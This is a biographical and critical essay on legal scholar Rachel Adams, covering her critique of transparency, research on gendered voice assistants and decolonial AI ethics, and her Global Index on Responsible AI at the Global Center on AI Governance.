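# Rachel Adams: from legal theory to the Global Center on AI Governance

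## Legal training and the doctoral critique of transparency

Rachel Adams is a legal scholar who studies how governments and other institutions steer artificial intelligence, and how the history of colonialism affects who has a say in it. She founded the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, and since January 2026 she has also been executive director of Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Her training was in literature, philosophy and human rights law, and her doctoral thesis was about transparency. Her posts include:

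- 2014–2016: senior researcher for civil and political rights, South African Human Rights Commission
- by 2018: researcher at the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African public research institute, and at the University of London's Information Law and Policy Centre
- 2020s: founding chief executive, Global Center on AI Governance
- from January 2026: executive director, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

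AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Adams's projects use "responsible AI" to mean AI whose design, use and governance respect human rights. The Center uses "Global Majority", a name for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas, alongside the older term "Global South".

### Cape Town and the Human Rights Commission

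According to a profile at The Conversation, Adams took a BA in English literature and philosophy at Royal Holloway, University of London, then an MPhil in human rights law and a PhD in jurisprudence (the philosophy of law) at the University of Cape Town. The online journal Philosophy World Democracy lists the MPhil as international human rights law, but this is at most a difference in label.

Adams took up the Commission post before completing the doctorate. Under South Africa's constitution, the Commission promotes human rights, looks into complaints and monitors how well the state respects people's rights. Civil and political rights, such as free expression, protest and the vote, concern a person's freedom and standing as a citizen, as distinct from rights to housing or health care. In those years the Commission also oversaw compliance with the Promotion of Access to Information Act of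 2000, which lets anyone request records from a public body, or from a private body if they need the records to protect a right. The author profile in GISWatch, a series of reports on human rights and the internet, gives the dates of Adams's post but not its duties, so it is unclear how much of the job concerned the Act.

Her publications from the time make it a reasonable guess. Adams and Adeleke (2016), in *Assessing the potential role of open data in South African environmental management*, asked whether published government data could help citizens take part in environmental decisions. They concluded that it could if the country passed a dedicated open data law, officials had the political will to compile the data, and ordinary people could access and use it. They wrote as reformers, treating disclosure as good and the problem as how to do it properly.

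### The argument of the thesis

A year later, in *The creation of 'a world after its own image'*, Adams (2017) set out to explain how and why transparency had become such a dominant idea. The quoted words match a line in the *Communist Manifesto* about the bourgeoisie remaking other nations in its own likeness. She observes that governments, political parties, companies and charities all profess transparency, yet the word remains vague, and academics have mostly praised it or looked for ways to get more of it. In her view, this lack of critical scrutiny is how the idea became powerful.

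Adams takes her tools from Michel Foucault (1926–1984), the French philosopher and historian. Foucault used "genealogy" to mean tracing how people came to accept an idea that now seems natural, and whose power the idea serves. He applied it to discourses, meaning all the statements and practices that determine what a person can sensibly say on a subject. Adams combines genealogy with two of Foucault's other lines of work, archaeology and governmentality. In archaeology, the researcher collects old statements, works out the rules that made them sayable at the time, and compares the result with the official history. Governmentality covers the ways authorities guide conduct without force, often by getting people to govern themselves.

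Adams reads transparency as a "régime of truth", Foucault's phrase for the arrangements by which a society sorts true statements from false ones and decides who may do the sorting. She calls this regime depoliticising, meaning roughly that it turns a dispute about who should hold power into a technical question about whether information is available. She ties it to neoliberalism, the outlook that takes markets as the model for running public life.

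Adams (2020) bases her argument in *Transparency*, the book that grew out of her thesis, on a definition of transparency as a practice of "making visible". She supports this definition with etymology (Latin *trans*, through, and *pareo*, to appear) and with a 1998 working group of the International Monetary Fund, which wanted institutions to be "accessible, visible and understandable". The word was first used literally, in printing and photography, for the medium that light passed through to make an image. Adams dates this use to the eighteenth century, which is too early for photography. She then turns to architecture and the designs for the Palace of the League of Nations. One of these, by Hannes Meyer and Hans Wittwer, took third prize in 1927. Bauhaus Kooperation describes the architects as guided by the League's aims, including transparency, but this is a modern curator's wording and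 doesn't show that anyone used the word politically in 1927.

Adams traces the idea that making a thing visible counts as knowing it to the "ocularcentric episteme" of the European Enlightenment. An episteme is the set of assumptions that determines what counts as knowledge in a given period, and an ocularcentric one treats seeing and knowing as nearly the same act. The link between the two is well supported. In *Transparency in Postwar France*, a history Adams draws on, Geroulanos (2017) shows that Descartes paired "clear" with true understanding and "obscure" with whatever hampers it, and relied on a natural light from God to make objects transparent to the mind. But Descartes wrote in the first half of the seventeenth century, so the habit predates the Enlightenment and is weaker evidence of what was distinctive about it.

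Adams's method is easiest to follow in her book's discussion of a 1946 resolution in which the UN General Assembly called for an international conference on freedom of information. The resolution declared that freedom a fundamental human right and "the touchstone of all the freedoms" to which the UN was committed. The usual history places it in a steady progression from the French Declaration of 1789, with its articles on free communication and on officials' duty to account for themselves, through Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, to a 2006 judgment against Chile in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised access to information as a distinct right. Adams asks what this history hides. Once people treat transparency as a universal right, it seems to have no author and no politics, and anyone who objects to it appears to be objecting to freedom.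 She recalls the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's rhetorical question about who can be against transparency.

Adams stretches the resolution in places. She says the UN decreed freedom of information a "moral obligation", but in the text she quotes, the obligation falls on the people who use the freedom, who must seek facts without prejudice and spread knowledge without malice. The freedom is also to gather and publish news, which is different from a duty on governments to open their files. Her point about universality holds, since the delegates did speak for everyone at a time when only four African states had seats in the UN.

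The thesis then turns to the Global South, where Adams says that transparency displaced other forms of governance by making them look illegitimate. She calls this "proselytisation", a word associated with missionaries. The book's example is the Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011 and whose members promise to open up their workings. In *Transparency universal*, the chapter on the partnership, Adams borrows the term "epistemic violence" from the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak for the harm of treating a people's way of knowing as though it were no knowledge at all. The partnership's terms show how this might happen. *Building a Global Norm on Open Government*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that its rules define transparency as government-held information that is open, comprehensive, timely and freely available. Member governments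 commit to promoting the practice as well as following it. A community that holds its leaders to account in face-to-face assemblies, for example, has nothing to publish that would count as transparency under this definition.

An obvious difficulty is that five of the eight founders were Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa. Adams could reply that power in Foucault's sense often works through willing adoption, and that the ministers who signed were not the people whose practices lost standing. That's a fair reply, but it makes the claim harder to test, since both resistance and enthusiasm would fit it.

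### Illusion, discipline and whiteness

In the next stage of the thesis, Adams describes a "dispositif", the web of laws, institutions and habits through which power operates at a given time. Within it, she argues, transparency gives people the illusion of a society they can see, know and understand. *The Illusion of Transparency* (Adams, 2018) develops this part of the thesis and explains the illusion in economic terms. She argues that every disclosure puts information into circulation and so makes it a commodity, a good that people produce and exchange. She then applies the French theorist Guy Debord's idea of the "society of the spectacle", in which commodities have so filled life that people mostly consume images of it. On this view, citizens with a great deal of published information mistake a picture of their society for the society itself.

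The paper adds trust, one of the benefits that campaigners for transparency promise, to the list of illusions. It also uses Henri Lefebvre and Slavoj Žižek to explain why the illusion should make people less politically active. Lefebvre held that a space which looks open and innocent conceals the power that shaped it. Žižek describes a permissive society, in which authority stops giving orders and presents its demands as free choices. In both cases, people see little to oppose. The argument is interesting but mostly theoretical. It rests on readings of Debord, Žižek and Lefebvre, although researchers could measure whether people who receive more government information become more trusting or less politically active.

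Adams also argues that the discourse of transparency produces "transparent subjects", people who are visible, as institutions are, and therefore open to discipline. Discipline is Foucault's term for the way people begin to correct their own behaviour when they know that others may be watching. The book covers this in a chapter subtitled "The Gaze Turns Inward", which has sections on self-disclosure and whistleblowing laws.

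Adams closes the thesis with its largest claim, cautiously suggesting that the enquiry "raises questions about an affinity" between transparency and a neo-colonial project to remake the world in the image of whiteness. Whiteness here is more a position than a skin colour, a centre that passes for neutral, so that everyone elsewhere appears to deviate from it. Transparency fits the description because it too passes for neutral. Adams also concludes that transparency is working towards its own absence, since a perfectly transparent pane is invisible and an ideal of total visibility is therefore also an ideal of vanishing. The link to whiteness is a serious historical hypothesis, but the conclusion about absence is closer to a play on the metaphor, and it is hard to say what event would confirm it.

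Adams's 116-page book, published by Routledge in 2020, extended the critique to new subjects. One chapter discusses fake news and artificial intelligence together under the term "hyperinformation society", which Adams connects with the philosopher Jean Baudrillard. Adams reasons that policymakers responded to misinformation by calling for more transparency, a questionable remedy if disclosure helps create the illusion. Another chapter examines whom access to information laws exclude. The publisher calls the book the first sustained critique of transparency in law and policy, which is generous given how much Adams owes to Mark Fenster's 2017 account of transparency as an evangelical campaign.

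### The case for disclosure laws

This argument is hard to make in South Africa, where disclosure has a strong local defence. Etienne Mureinik, one of the original architects of the country's access to information law, wanted a "culture of justification", in which the state must give reasons for what it does. *Paper Wars*, a book on the law, quotes his reasoning that officials who can keep their records secret feel "much weaker pressure" to defend their decisions than officials who must open their records to the public. This reasoning assumes only that officials behave differently when they may have to explain themselves, not that society is fully knowable.

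Writing about the corruption scandals around President Jacob Zuma in *Access to Information and Constitutional Accountability*, Calland found the Act a valuable tool for investigative journalists and opposition parties challenging those in power. It's hard to call that depoliticising, since if anything the records gave people something to fight about. Many South Africans who use the Act would also say that they see too little of what the state does. *Shadow Report 2017*, which Abdullah (2017) compiled for a network of access to information groups in the year of Adams's thesis, reported mixed feelings about sixteen years of the law, with improvement in only some aspects of compliance.

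Adams could partly answer this. Calland's key users are journalists and political parties, who already know how to frame a request and what to do if it is refused. A right that mostly serves the well organised creates the sort of exclusion Adams looks for in the book. But this would be an argument for making the law easier to use, the position Adams and Adeleke had reached in 2016.

A deeper problem is that "making visible" covers two different things. It can mean citizens obtaining a ministry's contracts, which lets the weak examine the strong, or a state collecting data on its citizens, which does the reverse. Adams groups "sunshine laws" and "surveillance" together as words about light and sight. They are related in that way, but the practices have opposite effects on power, and a critic of surveillance can consistently want more public access to government records. The argument would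 be stronger if Adams specified, case by case, who becomes visible to whom. Adams might also say more about who is acting, since the summaries often describe transparency itself as shaping, seeking and producing. Foucault's archaeology lends itself to this because it studies discourse instead of individual people, but a reader cannot easily check a claim about an abstract noun. The passages that name a lender or a partnership of governments are more persuasive.

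A genealogist can accept that the origins of an idea don't settle its worth. Showing that transparency has a particular history doesn't refute it, but gives us a reason to examine it rather than take it for granted.

Fola Adeleke, the co-author from 2016, reviewed the book in the *South African Journal on Human Rights* (Adeleke 2020). Adams has been an editor of the journal, so the reviewer had professional ties to her. His position on the Act suggests that a supporter of disclosure can accept much of the critique. Adeleke argues that misconceptions about the state, the public and the nature of official information have skewed the idea of transparency in South Africa, and that its assumptions need criticism. He still believes the law is meant to let the public hold the state to account.

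Evidence about the Open Government Partnership is less settled. *Pathways of Change*, a study that uses data from around the world, argues that the partnership could lead to genuine improvements in governance, both directly and indirectly. Meanwhile, the dominance of transparency that Adams set out to explain has become less secure. David Cameron proclaimed a "transparency revolution" in 2013, when the partnership had 61 members, but Keith (2025), in *The UK government is set to lead a global accountability initiative*, judged that revolution to be in retreat. Someone who accepts Adams's account might welcome the retreat as an opening for other kinds of governance, though on Mureinik's account governments that escape disclosure would be expected to explain themselves less.

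Adams did not soften the critique between the thesis and the book. The 2020 book ends with a part called "Resistance", whose only chapter is about resisting transparency. Adams's 2016 proposal for an open data law seems at odds with this position, but the two can be reconciled, since a lawyer may use transparency as a tool while doubting the reverence for it.

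## From human rights research to AI ethics, 2016 to 2023

Adams joined the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC) on 1 May 2016, with the thesis still unfinished. The HSRC (2016) announced the appointment without mentioning AI. It listed Adams's interests as human rights discourse, feminism in Africa, and the effects of privatisation and neoliberalism. It also said that Adams's job at the Human Rights Commission had involved writing the reports required by the Commission's mandate, drafting submissions to Parliament on proposed laws, and reporting to the United Nations on human rights in South Africa. Temba Masilela, who headed the unit Adams was joining, called the appointment a perfect fit with the unit's aim of making research more transparent, although, according to the same statement, Adams's thesis found transparency "elusive and exclusionary".

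### Job titles and advisory seats

Sources give different ranks for Adams at the HSRC. The 2016 statement has "chief research specialist", and Adams's profile at The Conversation gives that title for the whole of 2016 to 2021. The byline on Street Roots' *Artificial intelligence has gender bias problem* (2019), a reprint of an article Adams wrote for The Conversation, has "research specialist". GISWatch has "senior research specialist", as do *Dr Rachel Adams*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and the author note for a book of February 2021. Adams was most likely a research specialist first, then senior, then chief by 2021. The 2016 statement would then be either a mistake or a record of a post whose grade later changed, and The Conversation's profile would be applying the last title to all five years, as people often do on a CV. The Conversation's profile also dates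 the start of Adams's Human Rights Commission post to 2012, while GISWatch has 2014 and the 2016 statement gives no start date.

Adams did postdoctoral work at the Information Law and Policy Centre, part of the University of London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. GISWatch lists this alongside the HSRC job, so the two seem to have overlapped. In October 2018 Adams was turning the thesis into a book, then titled *Transparency, Biopolitics and the Eschaton of Whiteness* ("eschaton" is a theological word for the end of the world). Adams became an associate research fellow at the University of London in October 2020.

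Adams also advised two public bodies. She sat on the independent expert panel of South Africa's government-backed Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research. In Britain, she joined the advisory group of the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who monitored how police and councils used cameras in public places. By 2023, according to the Paris Peace Forum, she was on the Commissioner's oversight committee for cameras that read number plates.

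In Blythe's *Coded misogyny* (2020), a conversation with the AI researcher Susan Leavy, Adams said that South Africa's expert group on AI had just elected her chair, with the task of developing a national strategy. The profiles mention the panel but no chair, so it is unclear whether this was the same body. Adams also described a conference where people called for "agile laws" that could change overnight. She answered that lawmaking is slow on purpose, so that the public can take part and lawmakers can avoid mistakes.

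### Female voices and the law

Adams's first writing about AI came out of her London post. She and Nóra Ní Loideáin, who directed the Centre, wanted to know how companies had made Siri, Alexa and Cortana seem female, and whether the law could do anything about it. In *Gendered AI and the role of data protection law*, Ní Loideain and Adams (2018) begin with the names, tracing Siri to a Nordic name meaning a beautiful woman who leads you to victory, and Cortana to a video game character with a transparent, unclothed body. The names are weak evidence, because the designers said they had picked ones that speech software could easily recognise, and few users know any Norse etymology. The scripted replies are stronger evidence. When a user said "You're a bitch", Siri answered "I'd blush if I could" and Alexa thanked them for the feedback. Cortana's reply, that this wouldn't get them anywhere, was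 a mild rebuke.

Adams had a better example a year later in Samsung's Bixby, which offered both male and female voices. When told "Let's talk dirty", the female voice replied that it didn't want to end up on "Santa's naughty list", while the male voice replied that it had read that soil erosion was "a real dirt problem". The product and the request are the same, so the difference must come from how Samsung scripted the two characters. This is only one prompt, but it is the closest this work comes to a controlled comparison. In the same article, Adams claimed that every assistant on the market had a female voice by default, which was too strong, since Siri's default in British English was male.

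Most discussion of bias in AI at the time was about data. The standard example, which Adams also uses, is Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which had learned from past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women". Adams argued that a company can also build a stereotype into a product by design, and that cleaning up the data would not remove it. In the conversation with Leavy, Adams also said that the female design is an intentional attempt to obscure the device's ability to record people. This returns to a theme of the thesis, who is watching whom, but it is a guess about what designers intended, and Adams offers no evidence for it there.

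The legal argument is based on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Ní Loideáin and Adams argue that these rights include not only privacy but also freedom from sex discrimination, which Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. If daily use of an obedient female assistant teaches people to expect obedience from women, choosing a female voice for it is a form of indirect discrimination, and the company ought to consider this in the assessment. Ní Loideáin and Adams developed this argument into a journal article, *From Alexa to Siri and the GDPR* (2019).

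The argument needs evidence that using a voice assistant changes how people treat women, and the 2018 article has none. Data protection law is also an awkward fit, because the regulation covers what companies do with personal data, and Amazon could delete every recording without changing how Alexa sounds. Ní Loideáin and Adams partly concede this when they say that assessments should be only one part of a wider policy.

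Adams and Loideain (2019), in *Addressing indirect discrimination and gender stereotypes in AI virtual personal assistants*, also draw on the UN convention on discrimination against women, which obliges states to protect women from discrimination by private actors. They acknowledge that enforcement against multinationals has been limited, and the United States, home to Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, has never ratified the convention.

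*Female Servitude by Default and Social Harm*, a working paper that the Information Law and Policy Centre says they presented at Berkeley in 2019, examines whether the US Federal Trade Commission could treat the gendering of assistants as an unfair commercial practice. US law counts a practice as unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid. A buyer who can switch to a male voice would struggle to show this, and the women whom the stereotype harms may not be customers.

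Stanford's Gendered Innovations project took up the discrimination argument in a case study, but lawmakers mostly haven't. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), most assistants fall outside the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, and gender stereotyping is not serious enough to fall under the Act's bans. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments only for government systems.

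### Race, ethics and the colonial past

In the Corinium Intelligence podcast *South Africa's AI Ethicists Need to Talk About Race*, Adams also warned South African organisations against copying and pasting AI ethics frameworks, most of which rest on fairness, accountability and transparency. She wanted an ethics that took account of racialisation and colonial history and drew on ubuntu, a southern African idea that people understand themselves through others. After a webinar on AI in Africa, she told the HSRC that regulators could also draw on African human rights law, which emphasises traditional communities and state sovereignty. Relying on sovereignty is risky, since governments often invoke it to deflect criticism of their human rights record.

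Adams's article *Can artificial intelligence be decolonized?*, published in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* in April 2021, gave this argument a theoretical basis. It belongs to decolonial critique, which analyses how colonial hierarchies persist in knowledge, institutions and technology. Writers in this field distinguish colonial rule from "coloniality", the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for the ranking of peoples and their knowledge that continued after the colonies became independent. Movements at South African universities had recently drawn the same distinction, arguing that universities still favoured Western ways of knowing long after formal decolonisation.

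One of Adams's two charges against AI is that it continues "racializing dividing practices". Foucault used "dividing practices" for the ways institutions sort people into categories such as mad and sane, and Adams extends the phrase to sorting by race. Adams cites work ranging from 1916 experiments with intelligence tests on African children to Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software. The software got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

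An engineer might say that the gap came from skewed training data and that better data would close it. Adams's other charge, that AI ethics is itself a "colonial rationality", bears on this sort of repair. In a talk of March 2022, which Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022) summarises, Adams linked AI ethics to the Western ethics that once served to justify colonial rule, and accused the industry of three things:

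- testing high-risk technology in post-colonial countries, a form of "ethics dumping"
- evading ethical standards in places from Myanmar to Nigeria and Palestine
- using data from post-colonial countries to make AI for Western markets more ethical

On Adams's account, a firm can fix a biased system and still deepen the inequality between countries. For example, if a firm photographs thousands of people in Lagos so that its software works better on black customers in London, it extracts a resource from Nigeria while the benefit goes elsewhere.

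Adams had some experience of technology companies' role in AI ethics. In 2020 she sat on the seven-person board that chose eight African research projects on AI, ethics and human rights, for which Facebook had committed US$200,000. The HSRC (2020), which ran the scheme, lists two board members from Facebook and one from Google. The winning projects covered some hard subjects, including autonomous weapons and automated lending in Kenya. But none of their titles mentions social media, although UN investigators had reported in 2018 that people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

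Some of the sharpest criticism of this use of "decolonise" comes from other scholars of colonialism. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, a 2012 essay that Adams cites, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that the word means returning land and self-rule to Indigenous peoples. By that definition, making a dataset fairer isn't decolonisation, because it returns no land. Tuck and Yang say that applying the word to other reforms lets people feel they have dealt with colonialism when they haven't.

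One answer to the charge that decolonising AI is only a metaphor is that colonial rule worked through knowledge as well as land. University of Cape Town's *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy* (2026) argues that when colonisers dismissed local beliefs as superstition, they also discredited local resistance. If that's right, contesting whose knowledge goes into AI is literally part of decolonisation. This answers the charge fairly well, but it doesn't tell us what a decolonised AI system would be like. Adams's stated aim in the article is to find a basis for asking the question in its title, which is more modest than answering it. She does single out as important the work of data scientists who build tools for African languages, which a government could fund.

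### A rights guide for South Africa

Adams's other 2021 publication, *Human rights and the fourth industrial revolution in South Africa*, is much more practical. According to the HSRC, it began with a workshop that the Human Rights Commission, Adams's old employer, held in March 2020 about its own role as technology changed society. The Commission ordered a report from the HSRC, and Adams, Pienaar and colleagues (2021) turned it into the book. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a popular label for the current wave of technology, from AI and big data to biotechnology.

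The nine authors include Tseliso Thipanyane, then the Commission's chief executive, who also wrote the foreword. The book recommends strengthening the constitutional and statutory bodies that protect human rights. The Commission is one of those bodies, so the recommendation, which may well be right, didn't come from a disinterested party.

In *Human Rights and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in South Africa*, a review of the book, Sibanda (2022) describes its main argument that South Africa should deal with unequal access to technology and skills before it rolls out advanced systems, or those systems will widen the gaps between races, genders and regions. The book is cautious about AI in policing and the courts, citing harms in China, and recommends human rights impact assessments for new technologies. It also finds that South Africans have good legal rights, including under the access to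 information and data protection laws, but that officials don't properly enforce them. In Sibanda's summary, AI could help public services with their problems of transparency and accountability, a surprising claim in a book with Adams as lead author, a year after *Transparency*.

Sibanda thought that the authors put too much effort into drafting regulations, in a country that already has elaborate rights institutions, and too little into monitoring and winning over the officials who deal with the public. This seems slightly unfair given how much the authors say about enforcement. Sibanda's other complaint, that they missed the chance to show how technology could narrow inequality, is harder to dismiss. It would also apply to much of what Adams wrote in these years, in which she presents AI mostly as a threat.

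### Research ICT Africa and the Observatory

Adams moved to Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, as principal researcher in 2021. By November 2023, the Paris Peace Forum was listing her as director of AI and global programmes. Much of the work came under Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D), a four-year, CA$20 million programme that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Sweden's aid agency launched in December 2020. The UK Foreign Office joined in a later phase. Adams was also leading the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries. Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI* dates the index to December 2022.

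Adams was principal investigator of the Just AI Centre, an AI4D project with total funding of CA$1,247,800, according to AI4D's *Just AI Center*. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI* gives the project's dates as February 2021 to January 2026. The centre was meant to give African policymakers timely research on sustainable economies, emerging AI threats and data governance. Its premise was that AI is riskier where the state has little capacity to regulate it, and that policy should be "informed, but not driven, by experiences elsewhere", which repeats the earlier warning against copying and pasting.

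Adams's writing focused more on economics in *AI in Africa* (Adams, 2022), a policy brief. Adams observed that Africa plays a central part in the early stages of the AI supply chain, while foreign products that may not suit local priorities dominate African markets. The 2021 article had traced a similar dependence to coloniality, but readers could accept the brief's argument without any interest in decolonial theory. Adams recommended that governments build on their existing digital plans and prioritise infrastructure, data, computing power and skills.

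The African Observatory on Responsible AI was the other large AI4D project, but sources differ on who ran it and when it began. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes it as run by Research ICT Africa and led by Adams. HSRC's *African Observatory on responsible AI* also lists Adams as project leader, but another HSRC listing names Carolina Roscigno and Paul Plantinga instead. Perhaps Adams began the project at the HSRC and took it with her when she left in 2021, while former colleagues kept part of it. The Observatory's own project report covers 2021 to 2023, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *African AI Observatory* gives 2022 as the year it was established, which may be when it opened to the public.

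According to AI4D's *African Observatory on Responsible AI*, the project was meant to make Africa a leading voice in global debates about responsible AI. It had three research priorities: AI's effects on race, gender and ethnicity; its effects on democracy, especially elections; and laws to hold governments and companies to account. IDRC links the first to Adams's decolonization article, so the theory had some influence on what the funders paid for.

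In May 2022 the Observatory's team launched a network of African and Asian policymakers, which Research ICT Africa's *African Observatory on Responsible AI* links to Ghana, India, Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. Werner (2024), in *African Observatory on Responsible AI Releases Comprehensive Report on AI Governance*, summarises the team's other work to 2023. The team built an open directory of AI4D research, helped teach doctoral students short courses on gender and AI, and ran a series on African women in the field. It co-wrote reports with UNESCO on AI policy in southern Africa. It also led assessments of how ready nine southern and eastern African countries were to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

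Werner mentions no work on elections, although elections were a stated priority and several African countries were due to vote in 2024. The list also consists of activities, and a course or a directory does not necessarily change any law. The readiness assessments had the most direct route to policy, because they were meant to help governments put the UNESCO recommendation into practice.

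## The Global Center on AI Governance

By May 2024, Adams was running her own organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance. The Center's press release, *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024), described it as Africa's first think tank devoted to AI governance. In the release, Adams said that people and governments across the "Majority World" had too little power to set the terms of debate about AI, and that the Center would use local knowledge to correct this imbalance. Her 2021 article on decolonisation made much the same complaint, but ministers and funders can agree with this version without knowing Foucault's work.

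One profile of Adams dates the founding of the Global Center on AI Governance to 2023, but in the Center's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Adams and Fola Adeleke write that they set out in early 2024. The later date is more likely, since the Paris Peace Forum still listed Adams at Research ICT Africa in November 2023. The Center calls Adams "founder" in its press releases, while other accounts call Adeleke a co-founder. Both signed the annual report's "Note from our Founders", so "co-founder" seems fair.

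Adams is chief executive, Adeleke, her co-author from 2016, is executive director, and Leah Junck heads research. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) gives a team of 13. Both leaders have since taken university jobs abroad, Adeleke at Saint Mary's University in Canada in August 2025 and Adams at Cambridge five months later. They also hold two of the three seats on the board that oversees their work, and Crain Soudien holds the third. This is common in a young organisation, but it provides little independent oversight for one that asks governments for it.

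The Center started with two existing projects, the Observatory and the Index. It announced "A New Home for the African Observatory" on 17 May 2024 and a major grant for the Observatory that July. The Observatory came from Research ICT Africa, and according to AI4D's profile of Adams, she and Adeleke lead its second phase from the Center. The Index also moved from Research ICT Africa, which remained one of the collaborating organisations. The Index won a Paris Peace Forum award in 2022, and the Center published its first edition in June 2024, a month after the Center's launch.

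### How the Index scores a country

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) turns human rights law and the principles of AI ethics into a list of what a country should do, then measures whether countries do it. It covers 138 countries and 19 themes, such as gender equality, public procurement and access to remedies, grouped into the three dimensions of human rights, governance and capacities.

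For each theme, a researcher in the country looked for three kinds of evidence, which the Index calls pillars. "Government frameworks" are laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. "Government actions" are what the state has done, with or without a framework. The third pillar covers the work of universities, companies and civil society. Nineteen themes with three pillars each make 57 indicators, the number given in the Paris Peace Forum's *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024).

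Each researcher answered 1,862 questions, 98 per theme, about the two years to November 2023. A global team of assessors then reviewed all the answers. *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), by LIRNEasia, a partner organisation in Sri Lanka, calls the result the largest global data collection on responsible AI to date.

To score a country, Adams and colleagues put each theme on a scale of 0 to 100 for each pillar and averaged the themes. They adjusted the result by a coefficient built from existing data on how effective the country's government is and how freely non-state groups can work. Finally, they weighted the three pillars and added them up.

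Georgia shows how this works in practice. According to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*, the country got 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state work, with an overall score of 17.83. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% reproduce this exactly:

0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

No other set of weights in steps of five percentage points does. Georgia had written far more policy than it had acted on. Its score of 17.83 still placed it 60th, so more than half of the countries scored below 18.

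A score therefore measures documented activity on AI and rights, adjusted for how well the state works in general. The adjustment stops a government from earning full marks for a law that nobody enforces. But it also makes a country's AI score depend partly on data that may have nothing to do with AI. The score also doesn't measure harm. A country with little AI use or regulation would score badly even though AI had done its people little harm.

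The first edition's best-known finding was that 39% of the countries had national AI strategies, most of them hard to enforce. In July 2024 the Center apologised for an inaccurate map beside an item on Palestine in that edition. In *Statement Regarding Mapping Error in Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), it attributed the mistake to a technical error.

### The 2026 edition

In its 2024 report, the Center promised a new edition every year, but the second came out two years later. The Center released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025, so it leaves out any law passed in the nine months before publication.

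The Center also rebuilt the framework. It now has three pillars (AI policy, civil society engagement and "enabling conditions") and five dimensions (public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety). Researchers now record separately whether a policy exists and whether anyone is carrying it out, for example through a budget, a regulator or a monitoring system. This is the most useful change, because a government can easily publish a strategy without carrying it out. But it makes comparisons between a country's 2024 and 2026 scores unreliable.

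The annual report gives a figure of more than 100,000 data points. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's press release for the new edition, gives a figure of more than 68,000. The smaller figure covers evidence that the local experts collected, so the larger one may include data from other sources.

The average score was about 35 out of 100. Norway came first with 74.66, and the whole top ten was European. Brazil, in eleventh place with 63.3, ranked highest outside Europe. Countries that build leading AI did not necessarily rank high. The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, scored 53.34, and China scored 43.58, well below Kyrgyzstan's 51.64.

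The share of countries with any framework varies a good deal by subject:

| Subject | Countries with a framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 58% |
| AI literacy | 53% |
| Reskilling workers | 53% |
| Gender equality | 41% |
| Children's rights | 41% |
| Misinformation and violence that AI makes easier | 36% |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 35% |
| Protecting workers' rights | 29% |
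| Environmental effects | 27% |
| Disclosure of the government's own AI systems | 18% |

Governments have written more policy that helps people use AI than policy that protects people from it. Where frameworks exist, researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. For children's rights, they found such evidence in 27 of 55 countries. They also found credible evidence of governments misusing AI in 35 countries. Adams said that responsible AI "cannot be secured through principles alone", and called for enforceable duties, independent oversight and ways for people to seek redress.

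The press release presents the growth in the Global South favorably. Countries there covered an average of 4.7 of the Index's topics, up 88% from 2.5. The average in the Global North rose only 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1, but this was a larger increase in the number of topics, and the gap between the two groups grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The South's policies are also more often non-binding (78%, compared with 42% in the North). The EU's AI Act might account for some of that difference, if researchers counted this one law for every member state.

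Africa had the lowest regional average, 22. Only six of its 39 countries scored above the global average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Nigeria led the continent with 45.93 and ranked 38th in the world. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026), much of the praise Nigeria received was for AI training and the protection of children's data. African governments carried out 66% of their policies on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. A likely reason is that training schemes are popular and donors will fund them, while ethics rules may restrict the ministries that write them.

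### Disclosure, again

The bottom row of the table counts countries that require public disclosure of the algorithms governments use, for instance to decide who gets welfare or whom the police should watch. At 18%, or about 24 countries, this was the weakest indicator in the Index. Adams listed public disclosure among the things governments need, which is odd to find in her work because *Transparency* had ended six years earlier with a chapter on resisting transparency.

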